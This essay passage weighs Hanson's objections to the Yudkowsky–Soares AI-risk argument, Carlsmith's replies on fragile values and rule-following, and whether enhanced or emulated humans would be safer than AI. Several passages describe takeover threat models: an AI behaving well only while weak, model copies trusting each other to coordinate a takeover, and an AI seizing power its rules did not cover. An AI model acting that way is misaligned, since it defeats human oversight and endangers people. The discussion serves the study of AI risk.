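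One answer, in the discussion of his 2012 comment, is that calling a nuclear weapon or a computer virus our child is no reason to treat it like one. Someone has to show that AI resembles our descendants in the ways that matter.

One can also accept the conclusion that Hanson finds absurd, or a milder form of it. Bostrom's unconscious outsourcers descend from humans, and he still regards them as a catastrophe. Someone who shares his fears can consistently accept that the case against AI also counts against some changed humans. Hanson's reply is most effective against people who fear AI but assume that human descendants will be fine however they change.

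### Joy, prediction and lasting influence

Hanson also doubts three of the book's claims. One is that joy is rare. Yudkowsky and Soares think a machine could feel joy if someone carefully built it to, but don't expect this to happen by accident. Hanson thinks joy is probably common. Neither side has much evidence. Many animals seem to enjoy themselves, but mammals inherited similar brains from shared ancestors, so thousands of species are much weaker evidence than thousands of independent cases would be.

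If Hanson is right about joy, the future might be less bleak, but we would be no safer, because a joyful mind can still want our land. Joy alone would not satisfy Yudkowsky either, because he objects to a mind that replays its best experience forever, and such a mind presumably enjoys the experience.

Hanson also thinks that a mind's training or selection tells us something about what it will want. Falk Lieder, commenting on Hanson's essay, argues that our taste for sucralose was predictable. Any mind with limited abilities needs quick ways to detect that it is making progress, such as a taste for sweetness. Those detectors check only a few features, so something new that shares those features will trigger them falsely. If we can predict such failures in AI, we might be able to prevent them, or keep AI away from the situations that cause them, much as governments restrict access to addictive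 drugs. Another commenter, Erich Grunewald, replies that such predictions work for ice cream but not for poetry, chess or monasticism, which nobody could have deduced from natural selection.

Both are probably right, and how reassuring this is depends on what we need to predict. We might be confident that an AI system would want something resembling human approval, but not know whether that meant pleasing people or replacing them with puppets that always applauded.

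Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), points out that the comparison with evolution is unfair to AI developers in one respect. Evolution couldn't have made our ancestors want to spread their genes, because they had no concept of a gene. Language models learn what people mean by "honesty" and "helpfulness" from human writing early in training, so later training can build on those concepts. A model may still understand honesty without caring about it. Carlsmith also objects that pessimists count AI's bad behaviour in new situations as evidence for their view, but don't count its good behaviour there as evidence against it. His objection is fair, but developers can still be badly surprised, as they were in experiments where training on a few thousand examples of faulty code changed a model's conduct on unrelated subjects.

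Hanson also doubts that everything depends on what we put into AI at the start, the assumption that makes Yudkowsky and Soares's argument most frightening. He thinks there might be a long period in which people observe how AI systems behave and reward the behaviour they like, as parents do with children and companies do when they retrain a chatbot that insults customers.

This is his strongest point, but it depends on two conditions. People must keep enough power to reward and correct behaviour, and they must be able to recognise what they are rewarding. An AI system that behaved well only because it was still weak would pass every test until it was strong enough to stop behaving well. Genetically enhanced children meet both conditions far better. They spend almost two decades smaller and weaker than the adults around them, and parents have a lot of practice at noticing when a child is lying.

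### Speed, brains and pliable desires

Some people accept Hanson's parallel but say that AI would change faster than human descendants. He answers that human culture also changes quickly, and he doesn't see why clock time should matter. He would measure change against the number of events the creatures live through. By that measure, a thousand years' worth of experience would count as the same length of time whether it took ten centuries or one.

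But clock time matters a great deal to anyone who is still alive. Hanson himself argued in 2012 that faster change within a lifetime gives overlapping generations more to fight about. Someone with 40 years left to live will overlap with one or two new human generations. Digital minds running 1,000 times faster than humans would go through 40 generations a year, so the same person would overlap with 1,600 of them. Speed is therefore a real difference, but it separates biological humans from all digital minds, including ems.

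A better way to separate ems from AI is by the design of their brains. A participant in the discussion of Hanson's 2012 comment says that AI has a "value loading problem", meaning that someone has to give it the right values, and that ems don't, because they are copies of people who already have them. Another argues that disagreements between human generations, such as over which god to worship or which enemies to kill, are tiny compared with wanting to turn the Earth and everyone on it into computer hardware. Steven Byrnes, in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, reasons that if humans can bring about a good future, sufficiently human-like AI probably can too. But he means AI with good social motives, which he says nobody yet knows how to code.

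Hanson suspects that Yudkowsky and Soares give little weight to changes in human values because they regard culture as minor compared with DNA. He argued in Quillette that most of what shapes us now comes from culture. History partly supports both views, since human norms have changed enormously while drives and emotions have changed very little. The brain design that humans share therefore seems to limit how far ordinary human values can change. Those limits still allow for someone like Stalin, and they would disappear if someone learned to edit the brain's motives.

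The remaining proposal is that human desires are less pliable than those of AI. Hanson sees a much smaller difference than his critics do, because culture makes us quite pliable. He is right about whole societies over several generations. For individuals the difference looks large, since developers can change a model's conduct in an afternoon, while only something as severe as a brain injury could change most adults that quickly.

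However, being easy to change doesn't clearly make AI more dangerous. A mind that is easy to change can be easily repaired as well as ruined, so the danger depends on who changes it and whether it lets them.

### Whether fear of AI is a prejudice

Hanson often says that people who worry about AI "other" it, meaning that they treat it as an alien group to fear and control. As Carlsmith reconstructs the charge in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* (2024), they fear future AI systems more than future humans because they expect the AI systems to be more likely to kill people, seize property and overthrow governments, and to have values that would make the future worthless. Hanson denies both expectations. If he is right, the extra fear is only a bias in favour of one's own group.

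Carlsmith first rejects a few weak forms of the charge of intolerance. Yudkowsky and people like him generally do care whether digital minds suffer, and they don't mind that such minds run on silicon. Some differences also justify fear. If your neighbour Bob enjoys murder, it is reasonable, not intolerant, to try to stop him from gaining power. Even the most tolerant ethics has to make distinctions, since it must explain why you may own a laptop but not a slave.

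So the charge depends on whether Hanson's denials are correct. Carlsmith thinks Hanson relies too readily on human job roles and the law to keep AI similar to us and well behaved. A system can fit into an office without having an office worker's values, and laws may stop protecting humans once AI holds most of the power to enforce them.

Carlsmith is more interested in Hanson's other claim, that future humans will be much less like us than people who worry about AI assume. Hanson thinks human values have changed mainly through competition and accident, with little help from reasoning, and that they will keep changing even if nobody builds AI. Carlsmith doubts that the ancient Greeks would be as horrified by us as Hanson believes, at least once they had thought it over. Even if Hanson is right that our descendants will drift until their world is worthless by our standards, people who care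 about the future would have a reason to influence those descendants more while worrying just as much about AI.

Hanson's usual response is to ask whether we are glad that the Greeks didn't fix our values for us. Carlsmith thinks this is a bad test, because almost any creature is glad that its creators didn't replace it with something else. Even a future population that wanted to maximise suffering would be glad. He would instead ask whether the Greeks, after full reflection, would be glad that they hadn't fixed our values. Aristotle defended slavery. If good arguments would have changed his mind, preventing abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards. But Hanson says that arguments had little to do with such changes. Hanson seems to want us to accept that the Greeks would still be horrified by our values after reflection, and also to follow their example in letting the future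 go its own way.

This is a serious problem for Hanson, though he could answer that the Greeks had no right to control us, however they felt about the result. Carlsmith shares some of that discomfort, but he insists that influencing which minds come to exist isn't the same as brainwashing. If a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create a mind obsessed with paperclips, and you divert it towards another that will create a conscientious person, you haven't brainwashed anybody. He concedes that AI training is less innocent, because it reshapes a mind that is already partly formed.

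A commenter on the essay thinks Carlsmith misses another part of Hanson's charge, which concerns the assumption that all AI systems would be on one side. Clever people could in principle combine against everyone else, but they don't think of themselves as a group. An AI system planning a takeover would have to tell others, and any of them might report it. This resembles Bostrom's point about the tallest 90%, and it has the same weakness, because copies of one model may recognise and trust each other much more easily than clever people do.

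### When other people's values are dangerous too

Carlsmith's *An even deeper atheism* offers a different way to use Hanson's comparison against people who fear AI. If a small difference in values is enough to ruin a future under extreme optimisation, the argument for fearing AI also applies to humans, because their values differ from one another's and extremal Goodhart sets no minimum size for a ruinous difference.

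Carlsmith's friends who are happy with endless repeated bliss would create a future that Yudkowsky considers worthless. Utilitarians who want as much happiness as possible and those who only want to prevent suffering have similar brains, read the same blogs and agree about most everyday questions. Yet given unlimited power, the first group would fill the universe with bliss, while the second might prefer it to be empty. Even those who want bliss might disagree about which kind of pleasure is best. Selfish people are a more ordinary example, since each wants the galaxy for themselves.

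By the same reasoning, you couldn't trust your future self if your values shifted slightly after you read a book or fell in love. The only safe ruler of the universe would be you, at this moment. Neither Carlsmith nor Yudkowsky holds this view. Carlsmith thinks a great many people with such power would produce something much better than a universe full of paperclips. But he thinks anyone who relies on fragility to condemn AI needs to explain why the argument doesn't also apply to other people.

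Many people answer that humans would come to agree if they reflected for long enough, which Carlsmith calls a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Yudkowsky says AI reflection might go wrong because reality corrects false beliefs but not bad goals, and this is equally true of people. Having similar brains probably makes humans more likely to agree, but it's hard to say how much agreement would be enough.

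Carlsmith concludes that the problem may have more to do with power than with values. People have never had identical goals. They live together partly because no one is powerful enough to rearrange the universe, and constitutions exist to keep it that way. The earlier example with the table can illustrate this. Suppose the mind that ignores variety controls only nine-tenths of the 70 units, and someone else spends the remaining 7 on variety. The future is then worth

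31.5 × 31.5 × 7 ≈ 6,946,

or about 55% of the best possible result, where total control would have made it worth nothing. But dividing power among several minds helps only if some of them care about what the others neglect. Carlsmith points out that a world shared between makers of staples and makers of thumbtacks would be hardly better than one full of paperclips, and that humans might still be dead in it.

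One reader objects that this reasoning would make ordinary population growth a disaster, since every new person has slightly different values from yours and reduces your share of the world's power. Yet few people would expect to be better off on an Earth with 800 million people than on one with 8 billion. The reader thinks the same might be true of adding billions of AI systems, if they weren't warlike, joined our culture and didn't unite against us.

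The objection works because a smaller share of a larger total can be worth more. If ten times as many people produced twenty times as much, through specialisation and invention, each person would have a tenth of their previous share but twice their previous income. Newcomers with different values are therefore not a loss in themselves. But the gain depends on the reader's conditions, which the settlers who took over much of Australia didn't meet.

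### The version of the argument that survives

In his 2025 essay, written shortly before he joined Anthropic, Carlsmith accepts that a mind pursuing long-term goals extremely hard would probably create a worthless world unless it gave some real weight to exactly the right things. But he thinks this fragility applies less to motives to follow rules, because rules about how to act can tolerate much more error. Most of us trust our neighbours without knowing what they would do if they controlled a galaxy, because we mainly need them to follow a few rules, such as not lying and not breaking into houses.

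Carlsmith compares sorting photographs of cats with creating the most cat-like image possible. A program with a slightly odd concept of a cat will still sort nearly all the photographs correctly, but the image it rates as most cat-like may not look like a cat at all. Honesty can work like sorting. Bob and Sally may disagree about whether some far-fetched evasion counts as a lie and still both be trustworthy in practice. An AI system could have an odd concept of honesty, which Carlsmith calls "schmonesty", that ruled out nearly all the same actions as ours. The system would be safe if its concept also ruled out the actions that mattered, such as deceiving people to take control.

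This doesn't make such a system safe by default. If it also pursued some ambitious goal, it might find a way to seize power that its rules didn't cover, or decide that the goal was important enough to justify breaking them. The stranger its concepts were, the harder it would be to predict where they would fail. Carlsmith still considers it extremely dangerous to trust that machines with alien motives and more intelligence than us will turn down power.

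A mind is likely to destroy most of what we value if it gives no weight to something essential, pursues distant goals without rules that reliably limit it, and has enough power that nobody can stop or correct it. None of these conditions is specific to AI, so a human dictator with an edited brain could meet all of them. The broader claim that any change in values ruins the future is wrong, because it would also apply to our grandchildren and neighbours, whose values also differ from ours.

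Hanson is therefore right that the argument applies to humans as well, but not equally to all changed minds. Genetically enhanced people would start with human motives, grow up slowly and live among others who could restrain them, so few would be likely to fully meet even one of the conditions. Ems could gain power quickly, but they would lack something essential only if the original person lacked it, the copy was faulty, or editing or harsh selection removed it. An AI system might lack it from the beginning and still behave well enough that nobody noticed.

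## Whether enhanced or emulated humans would be a safer route than AI

Some people who fear AI want to make humans much more intelligent, or copy human brains into computers, and put those minds to work before anyone builds a superintelligent machine. The enhanced people or copies could then solve the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI system reliably pursue the goals its makers intend, or find some other way to avoid a catastrophe.

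Yudkowsky and Soares favour making people more intelligent. They call humans "pre-aligned" in *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, on their book's website, because people share basic motives and can usually follow one another's reasoning. They add that some very clever people are also very kind, and that humans have some ability to tell them from sociopaths. They think that researchers "one or two steps beyond Einstein" might succeed in aligning a superintelligence on the first critical try. If such people could not solve alignment, they might still write better treaties, or advance medicine so quickly that there was less reason to rush into AI.

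The mathematician Tsvi Benson-Tilsen now works on raising human intelligence. According to Genetic Literacy Project's *Singularity crisis ahead?* (2026), he spent seven years at MIRI working on how to keep AI from destroying humanity, and concluded that no one, himself included, was smart enough to solve the problem. His *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* sets a target of many people with intelligence seven standard deviations above average, which would occur naturally in about one in a trillion births.

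That is a gain of 105 IQ points, to a level where test scores mean little. Choosing the best of ten embryos with today's best polygenic score adds about 7 points, so reaching the target would take about 15 rounds, even if every round worked as well as the first. The plan therefore depends on techniques that no clinic can yet offer.

### Whether smarter people would only build AI sooner

Some people with enhanced intelligence would presumably work on making AI more powerful. Bostrom (2014), in *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, accepts that machines would overtake us sooner if humans were enhanced, but thinks it would be better on balance to have more competent people overseeing the change.

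Benson-Tilsen (writing as tsvibt, 2025) defends enhancement with a "reversal test" in *HIA and X-risk part 1*. He argues that hardly anyone thinks making people less intelligent would lower the risk from AI, and that it would be a strange coincidence if the present level of intelligence were the safest. More intelligence would therefore probably help. He admits that this is not a proof. The first step is also doubtful, because people who weren't intelligent enough to write software could not have built a dangerous AI.

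Benson-Tilsen has a better argument about trial and error. People can build a powerful AI by failing many times and learning from each failure, but they may get only one attempt at a safe superintelligence, so they need to understand it beforehand. Extra brainpower should therefore help safety more than it helps the race to build AI. He also expects smarter researchers to see the danger sooner and to make it embarrassing for others to ignore. He wants enhancement to be widely available, because a small group with sole access might use it to escape regulation.

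A commenter on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* expects enhanced people to do better research on both safety and AI's abilities, which would leave humanity in much the same position. Suppose, for illustration, that at today's pace dangerous AI is 30 years away and a solution to alignment is 60. If enhancement doubled the speed of both, AI would arrive in 15 years and the solution in 30, so AI would still come first. The order would change only if the speedup factor for safety research were more than twice the factor for research on AI's abilities.

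Whether enhanced humans would be a safer route than AI depends partly on who employs them. Many very clever people already choose to build AI rather than do safety research. Benson-Tilsen replies that this is a hard social problem that needs more brainpower. That may be true, but enhanced people would enter the same job market decades before they could reform it.

### Running researchers faster

Emulation would be a shortcut, because it could copy adults who were already good at the work. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a 2023 dialogue, discusses a plan by the researcher known as davidad to create human emulations before 2040. The plan is attractive because it would run safety researchers faster, without having to make them more capable. Davidad presented it at a workshop run by the Foresight Institute, a technology non-profit that describes emulation as a way to get "human-aligned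 software intelligence".

In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman, Salamon calculates how much time a lead in emulation might give a country to prepare for AI. The United States was about four years ahead of its nearest rival in building the atomic bomb. If a country had the same lead in emulation and its ems ran at 1,000 times human speed, it would have 4,000 years of working time. It could also test an em in a difficult role, restore it from a saved copy and test it again.

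*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* makes this look far too hopeful. The essay estimates that the first ems could run at no more than about five times human speed, because thousands of chips would have to synchronise at every step. At that speed, an em would experience 20 years in four calendar years. The essay also estimates that running one em would cost about $40,000 an hour. Even at five times human speed, each hour of work the em experienced would cost $8,000, compared with about $200 for an hour of a senior human expert's work.

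The same essay doubts that ems would be more trustworthy than AI. Researchers can inspect the inside of a language model more easily than a brain, and slight errors in copying might produce somebody who was "effectively drunk or insane". This is a good reason to distrust the first ems, but a weaker reason to distrust an accurate copy of a decent person. We would know the copy's motives from decades of that person's conduct, whereas we know an AI system's conduct only from situations it has already been in.

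### Research that gets only part of the way

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) examines three supposed advantages of emulated humans over AI: we would understand them better, they would have human motives, and the change would happen more slowly. He sees no clear reason to count on a slower change, though emulated humans would need more computing power than an efficient AI and so might have less spare hardware to spread into. He says that how reassuring human motives are depends on your view of human nature.

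Bostrom is more worried that research on emulation might teach scientists enough about the brain to build "neuromorphic" AI, which borrows some of the brain's methods without copying any particular person. He thinks this is a bad way to reach superintelligence, because scientists could succeed before they understood what they had built. The AI would have some of the brain's abilities but not necessarily any person's kindness.

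*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* accepts that a true emulation would be very helpful. Its main objection is that solving anywhere from 5% to 95% of the problem would be harmful, and that most projects would end up in that range. Researchers who couldn't measure how neurons change over hours, for example, might train a program to fill the gap. The result might behave like the original person for 30 seconds and then gradually become something alien. Finding a learning method that works is easier than finding the one humans use. Companies would also want the partial results. One called Flourish has raised $500 million, and one of its neuroscientists hopes to discover the brain's "core algorithm".

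Participants in the dialogue about davidad's plan worry about the same difference between a human-like system and a "humanish" one that behaves similarly but works differently inside. One of them thinks researchers could tell the two apart by checking whether an emulation's responses have the same causes as a biological brain's. This check would help researchers reject a bad copy, but it wouldn't stop someone else from using what the researchers had learned.

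Some brain research might help make AI safe much more than it would help make AI capable. The participant who expects enhanced people to do both kinds of research distinguishes the cortex, which learns, from a few thousand small groups of neurons that produce innate drives such as loneliness and perhaps compassion. Understanding the cortex could make AI more capable, while understanding the drives might show how to make AI kind and would add little to its abilities. Scientists now describe about ten of these groups a year, so finishing would take centuries, but a complete wiring diagram could show them which groups to study first. A reply in the same discussion is that people have often promised research of this kind, and that funders couldn't tell which promises were good. Both sides agree that a project aimed at full emulation would probably do harm.

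### Two dangers, one after the other

Even a perfect emulation wouldn't remove the danger from AI. Bostrom points out that AI is ultimately the more powerful kind of machine intelligence, so a second transition, from ems to AI, would follow. Humanity would have to survive both. If the chance of catastrophe is 20% in each, the total is

1 − (0.80 × 0.80) = 36%,

which is worse than a single transition with a risk of 30%. The probabilities here and in the table are all invented.

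| Route | Risk from ems | Risk from AI | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to AI | none | 30% | 30% |
| Ems first, and AI becomes somewhat safer | 20% | 20% | 36% |
| Ems first, and AI becomes much safer | 20% | 10% | 28% |
| Straight to AI, for a pessimist | none | 90% | 90% |
| Ems first, for a pessimist | 40% | 40% | 64% |

If going straight to AI has a 30% risk and the em transition has a 20% risk, ems are worth having only if they reduce the later risk from AI to below 12.5%. Salamon thinks they probably would help, because people could design safety measures for ems in advance, and ems could then prepare for AI with more time and better coordination. But competition among ems could speed up the race to build AI.

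The case for emulation is weaker if the research might produce neuromorphic AI instead. Suppose neuromorphic AI would carry a risk of 45%, and successful emulation would lead to the total of 28% in the third row. A 12% chance of producing neuromorphic AI would then cancel the benefit of the research. For the pessimist, if neuromorphic AI had a risk of 95%, emulation research would still be worth trying unless the chance of producing neuromorphic AI was above 84%.

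People who expect AI to kill everyone therefore have the most reason to gamble on ems. But *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* also predicts that superhuman AI will wipe out humanity, and still opposes the research on the grounds that success is so unlikely. Bostrom adds that anyone confident that ems will come first anyway has no reason to hurry them, since a later transition would leave more time to work on controlling AI.

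Genetic enhancement also adds a first transition, but a much milder one, because enhanced children would grow up slowly among other people and couldn't copy themselves.

### Whom to copy first

Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Uploading Brain into Computer*, compare choosing the first person to emulate with "deciding what sort of god we would like to have". They would look for a volunteer between 21 and 65 who is a competent researcher, has long been happy, avoids conflict, and cares more about other people's welfare than about power. They advise against a popular election. Early American astronauts trained for a year, and a similar period would let the selectors get to know the candidates and give the candidates time to withdraw. Feygin and colleagues would also exclude the project's staff and their families, who might feel pressed to volunteer. For the same reason, the Human Genome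 Project barred its laboratory staff from donating DNA.

These are sensible precautions, but none of them shows how a person would behave with power that no human has ever had. Romans remembered even Nero's first years as emperor as a time of good government. In the Australian survey described earlier, people who prized kindness were no steadier in it than anyone else, perhaps because social pressure keeps most people kind. An em that nobody could oppose would feel very little of that pressure. An em that disliked conflict could also be dangerous, since it might obey whoever owned its hardware.

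Who is copied first would matter less if many others were copied soon after, but *Replication Ethics* (Kent, 2019) explains why they might not be. Scanning one brain and copying the result a thousand times would probably cost much less than scanning a thousand brains, and engineers would have to make only one emulation run efficiently. Salamon warns that the copies of a single person could take over, either by outcompeting everyone else or by hacking into more computers. They would share the same ambitions and, at first, trust each other completely.

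Suppose that 5% of candidates would become tyrants if they could, and that the selectors reject 80% of them along with 20% of the decent candidates. About 1.3% of those who pass would be potential tyrants. If the project copied only one person, there would be a 1.3% chance that every em was a tyrant. If it copied 100 people, there would be a 73% chance of at least one tyrant among them, but the others would almost certainly outnumber the tyrants.

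A hundred different people would be safer only if the others could stop a tyrant in time. An em that could secretly make a million copies of itself would soon outnumber the others, so controlling copying would matter at least as much as choosing the right people. The 5% may also be too low, because the people most eager to become the first em might be the least suited to it.

### Making people better as well as cleverer

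In 2008 the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu warned that enhancing intelligence without improving morals could be disastrous, because it would speed up science and put the means of mass killing into more hands. Salamon quotes Yudkowsky's joke that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. By that rule, raising everyone's IQ by 7 points would bring the danger forward by about ten years.

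Persson and Savulescu therefore argue for moral enhancement, which means using drugs, genetic changes or other biological methods to improve people's motives. They originally wanted it to be compulsory. The philosopher John Harris objects that it would take away our freedom, and thinks cognitive enhancement would make us moral enough. But Rakić and Ćirković (2016) point out in *Confronting Existential Risks With Voluntary Moral Bioenhancement* that people can understand that racial prejudice is wrong and still act on their prejudices.

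Rakić and Ćirković want moral enhancement to be voluntary. They fear that governments will otherwise try to prevent man-made catastrophes with surveillance so thorough that it leads to totalitarian rule. People who thought further ahead and respected each other's liberty might avoid both the catastrophes and the totalitarianism. Savulescu and Persson imagined a "god machine" that would remove a person's wish to do something immoral as soon as it arose. Rakić and Ćirković object that officials would be deciding what people were allowed to want, even if an elected government ran the machine.

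Voluntary enhancement would miss the people who most need it. One of Rakić and Ćirković's examples is someone making a deadly germ in a basement. Suppose that 8,000 people would do this if they could. If 99% of humanity accepted enhancement, and the 8,000 were as willing as everyone else, 80 dangerous people would remain. But people who want to kill everyone are unlikely to sign up for treatment, so the number remaining might be close to 8,000. Compulsory enhancement might reach them, but it would give governments exactly the power that Rakić and Ćirković fear.

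It is also unclear what the treatment would be. Rakić and Ćirković admit that they can't tell when their goals will become achievable. Simple changes to emotion could easily go wrong. More empathy might make people favour their own families even more, and less aggression might make them easier for a dictator to rule.

Rakić and Ćirković also disagree with Agar, who expects beings of higher moral status to sacrifice us. They argue that morally enhanced beings would feel a duty towards the people who made their existence possible, and that even ordinary humans hesitate to annihilate other species. But humans have annihilated many species, mostly without meaning to. Agar also worried about morally justified sacrifices, which a strong sense of duty wouldn't prevent.

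Moral enhancement makes more sense for the few people a project might emulate. The selectors could require it of each candidate and watch the effects for years before the scan. Nobody outside the project would have to take part. The selectors would still have to agree on what counts as an improvement.

### Whether there is time

A child from an embryo selected in December 2026 might begin useful research at about 25, in 2052. *FAQ: Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?* supports the genetic route but concedes that this route is "almost totally useless" if AGI arrives within 15 years. If AGI has a 5% chance of arriving each year, there is a 28% chance that it will not have arrived after 25 years. At 10% a year, that chance falls to 7%.

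The FAQ argues that starting early is worthwhile even so. Suppose that enhanced people will eventually make the world safe, and that work done now would bring this forward from 50 years away to 40. The benefit is the chance that AGI would have arrived in between. With a yearly chance of 5%, that is

0.95⁴⁰ − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 5%,

and with a yearly chance of 10% it is about 1%. A reduction of one percentage point in the risk of extinction would be worth a great deal. But at 20% a year the benefit is only about one-hundredth of a percentage point, and all these figures assume that the enhanced people would certainly succeed.

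The FAQ argues that AGI is probably not so close, because today's AI gets most of its ability from imitating human work and remains weak at forming new concepts. It also predicts that AI will do little to speed up the most important research, because that research isn't limited by coding. This prediction has become harder to defend. METR's assessment of Anthropic, which measured improvement in the models themselves, attributed most of the recent speed-up to AI's help with research.

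Enhancing adults would avoid waiting for children to grow up, but nobody knows how to do it. Researchers can learn which genes matter from millions of living people, whereas an experiment on one adult brain would, according to the FAQ, take about a year and produce a single result. The FAQ predicts that adult enhancement will take decades unless a government funds it on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

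The genetic route would probably matter only if governments stopped the development of more powerful AI until at least the 2050s. A ban with a 5% chance of collapsing each year would have only a 28% chance of lasting 25 years. For an even chance, the yearly risk would have to be below about 2.7%. The ban would also have to cover every country able to train advanced AI and keep working as computers got cheaper and methods improved.

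Emulation might need a much shorter ban, though an unusual one. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* suggests that AGI could help to create ems within about a year. If so, governments would have to let AI reach that level, use it to copy brains, and prevent anyone from developing it further in the meantime. The essay puts the chance that ems would be useful for safety at 10%, and the chance that politics would then allow such a ban at another 10%, or 1% for both. It estimates that spending $100 million on emulation now would bring ems forward by only about nine days. Even if the ban lasted for the length of time that made speed most valuable, those nine days would add less than one percentage point to the chance that ems arrived before it collapsed.

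The FAQ answers that a ban also needs a purpose, because AI would be no safer at the end of it if nobody had used the time. Fertility clinics and brain laboratories would therefore have to keep working during the ban. Regulators would again face the problem of neuromorphic AI, since a laboratory learning to copy a brain might also be learning to build the AI they had banned.
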